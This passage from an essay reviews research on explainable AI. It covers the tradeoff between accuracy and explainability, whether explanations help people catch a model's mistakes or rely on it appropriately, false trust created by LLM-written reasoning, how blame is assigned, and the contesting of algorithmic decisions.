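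The team then asked 112 people to trade accuracy against explainability, using a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to the reverse. On average, people favored accuracy, and they favored it more when the stakes were high. A study of 1,344 Americans found the same overall preference, but the effect of the stakes was extremely small.

The slider steers people toward accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone explains it. The instructions also described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge may have made it more attractive. The slider answers do not show what people would choose when the tradeoff is small. For example, a bank that chose a short formula over a deep network might give up only a percentage point or two of accuracy, or nothing at all if Rudin is right about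 such decisions.

Two citizens' juries considered a more realistic choice at much greater length, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, chosen to resemble the English population, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use they voted for one of three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, the second was as accurate as the expert and partly explained them, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

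| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons for these votes had more to do with how people could use an explanation than with the stakes. A rejected job applicant could use it to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also thought data on hiring and crime were more likely to be biased, and that explanations would help people notice the bias. High stakes alone cannot account for the votes, since a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend can also ruin a life.

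One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you won. That argument works well for the patient who gets the kidney, but the patients the system passes over are in much the same position as a refused borrower. Another juror wrote that an explanation was "only relevant for cases that go wrong and an enquiry is launched". Accountability matters most in those cases, so jurors who voted for the unexplained system did not always think explanations were worthless.

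The 36 jurors were too few to represent a country. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems for recruitment, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. The choice of witnesses may also explain part of the difference between the votes on the medical scenarios and the others. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from people close to the patients, including someone waiting for a kidney, but in the others they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts rather than from rejected applicants or defendants.

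### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people can use explanations of a model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple weighted sum, which a person can follow directly. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's answer. The model used either two facts about each apartment or all eight. The versions gave nearly identical predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

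The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact model's weights predicted its answers best. But people who could see the weights corrected the apartment's price less than people who could not, even though the weight responsible for the mistake was on their screens. The second experiment repeated the result with prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

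People who saw the simple model's weights did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments either, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The clear model succeeded on one of DARPA's proposed measures, whether users can predict what a system will do, but it did not help people decide when to rely on it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had too much to look at and overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

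This is a useful warning about interpretable models, but it does not refute Rudin's case for them. The doctors who discovered the asthma error were examining a model in their own field before anyone used it on patients. People pricing a dozen apartments for a flat $2.50 fee had less knowledge and less reason to be careful. They were more like loan officers working through a pile of applications than like auditors.

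Earlier studies had often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the people, so anything that made people follow it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%, so using the AI without people would have been the most accurate option.

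The team therefore chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. It recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or a person.

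On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change. No form of explanation did significantly better than showing only the AI's answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

For beer reviews and law questions, the averages hide that explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less from seeing such obvious errors.

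These tasks may also give explanations little chance to help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In the one on whether texts were positive or negative, it finds that the explanations contained little that people could not already work out for themselves. For example, someone reading a beer review can recognise "delicious" as praise without a program highlighting it. In the other experiment, explanations reliably improved people's judgements of deceptive text. But if the AI is much better than people at detecting deception, as it was with the hotel reviews, some of that improvement may again come from people following the AI more often. Explanations might help more in medicine or lending, where a model can use patterns that a person would miss.

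### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce fluent explanations for almost any answer, right or wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people judge such answers when they cannot check them. They gave high school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions and paid participants 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

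| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

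Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both, but not for written reasoning, which made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People shown arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. However, with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, they accepted only about seven fewer than people shown no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

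The difference was larger when people rated whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes to 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the written reasoning, even though a different model had written the arguments after the answers were produced. The written reasoning may not be faithful either, but it came from the model that answered. People's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer.

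Other recent experiments have found broadly similar results, with some disagreement. Palod and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberately flawed reasoning, in which people who trusted the model more noticed fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and people who miss an error have no reason to lose trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the research on reliance conflicting and suggests explaining why a model is uncertain, as well as why it gave its answer.

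In several of these experiments, the aids that seemed to help people resist a wrong answer gave them a reason to doubt it, such as an opposing argument, an inconsistency or a note that an apartment was unusual. A bank explaining a refusal has little incentive to include the case against its decision, so an applicant would probably need that from someone else, such as a lawyer or a regulator.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

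Most research on explainable AI does not test whether explanations help people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on the subject, found with a librarian's help. Only 253 mentioned testing or feedback by people in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people.

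The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that mentioned its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite a smaller review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had tested their methods with users, but even that rate would leave most methods untested. The quality of the tests is also a problem. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and many only asked people whether they found the system explainable. A yes to that question is weak evidence, because people also gave high ratings to arguments that had played no part in producing the answer.

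### Whether explanations shift the blame

The experiments so far concern people who use an AI's advice, but accountability also involves people who have to decide who was at fault. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations could make it harder to hold developers responsible.

First, people blame someone partly for acting on bad reasons. A program that appears to give reasons may therefore look like something that can deserve blame, and people may blame it instead of the company that built it. Second, an explanation can make the person affected by the decision seem to be in control. If a bank tells an applicant that another €6,000 of income would have got her the loan, the refusal can look like her own failure, even if she has no way of earning more. Third, developers choose what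 the explanation contains, so they can deliberately encourage either impression. Lima and colleagues recommend models that people can follow directly and binding regulation.

Three of the four tested the first part a year later in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first study, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI had rejected. Some received no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and others read that the AI had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved.

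The ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much people blamed the developer, the company or the AI. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI. A second study, with 406 people, described a hospital whose AI had classified a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. The explanation about her sex again increased blame for the developer. People blamed the hospital more when she died than when she received medication.

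These results count against the idea that explanations generally move blame to the machine, and suggest that an explanation that reveals discrimination can direct blame at people. But the first study was designed to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a small one. Also, a company that discriminates wouldn't normally say so in its explanation. The studies didn't measure how much people blamed Taylor, so the part of the argument about applicants and patients remains untested.

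In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acting as mock jurors divided the fault for harm involving AI between the victim, the organisation that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. A third gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. The AI's share often went to the victim and the user. The experiment does not connect this shift to explanations, but it suggests that if an explanation made an AI look guilty, the victim could end up bearing more of the fault.

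Users also have reason to worry about their own accountability, since a doctor who follows an AI's advice may have to justify the treatment later. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments for and against the view that this requires an explanation from the AI. Some writers think that a doctor who acts on a prediction without knowing the factors behind it may fail in due diligence, while others think the system's accuracy is enough justification. An explanation could help a doctor defend a decision without having improved it, which would benefit the doctor but not obviously the patient.

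Withholding an explanation can also shift blame. Nussberger and colleagues mention a Covid-19 vaccine distribution plan that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Campolo and Crawford feared this kind of excuse, and explaining the formula removed it.

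### Contesting a decision

The same explanation can make a loan applicant look at fault or give her grounds to fight the decision, depending on whether anyone with the power to change it has to listen. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that people need explanations to make a solid case, and that these should cover how an organisation built and used the system as well as how the system reached a particular result. An applicant could then dispute the bank's choice of data as well as the income recorded for her.

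There is less agreement about what a right to contest should include. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examined submissions about a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. The people and organisations who wrote them saw contesting a decision as a way to protect individuals, much like contesting a decision made by a person, but disagreed about what it involved.

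According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), research on human decisions shows that people think a procedure is fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest the result, and fairer still when someone new reviews it. Feeling fairly treated matters, but a company could produce that feeling with an appeals process in which almost nobody wins. The number of wrong decisions overturned on appeal would be better evidence of accountability.

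None of these experiments measures that number. Most were online and used short tasks or invented stories, and the participants had little to lose. Real borrowers and defendants have much stronger reasons to study an explanation and may have a lawyer's help, but they may also be frightened, short of time or unable to understand it.

A few studies have come closer to courtroom conditions, though none reproduces a trial or an appeal. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) asked people to judge expert evidence about whether bullets matched, some of it based on an algorithm. Participants rated the evidence as highly reliable and credible in every condition, which left little room for any difference to appear. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) concerns state court judges who received explanations of how different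 facts would have changed a defendant's risk score. The title's question is reasonable for a judge, who has to decide about the actual defendant, but such an explanation would be more useful to a defendant trying to show that one wrong entry had raised the score.

A direct test would need decisions that researchers already knew to be right or wrong. The researchers could explain a random half of the decisions, let everyone appeal to an independent reviewer, and compare how many wrong decisions the reviewer reversed in each half. They would also have to count the right decisions that the reviewer reversed, because an explanation can help someone argue persuasively against those too.
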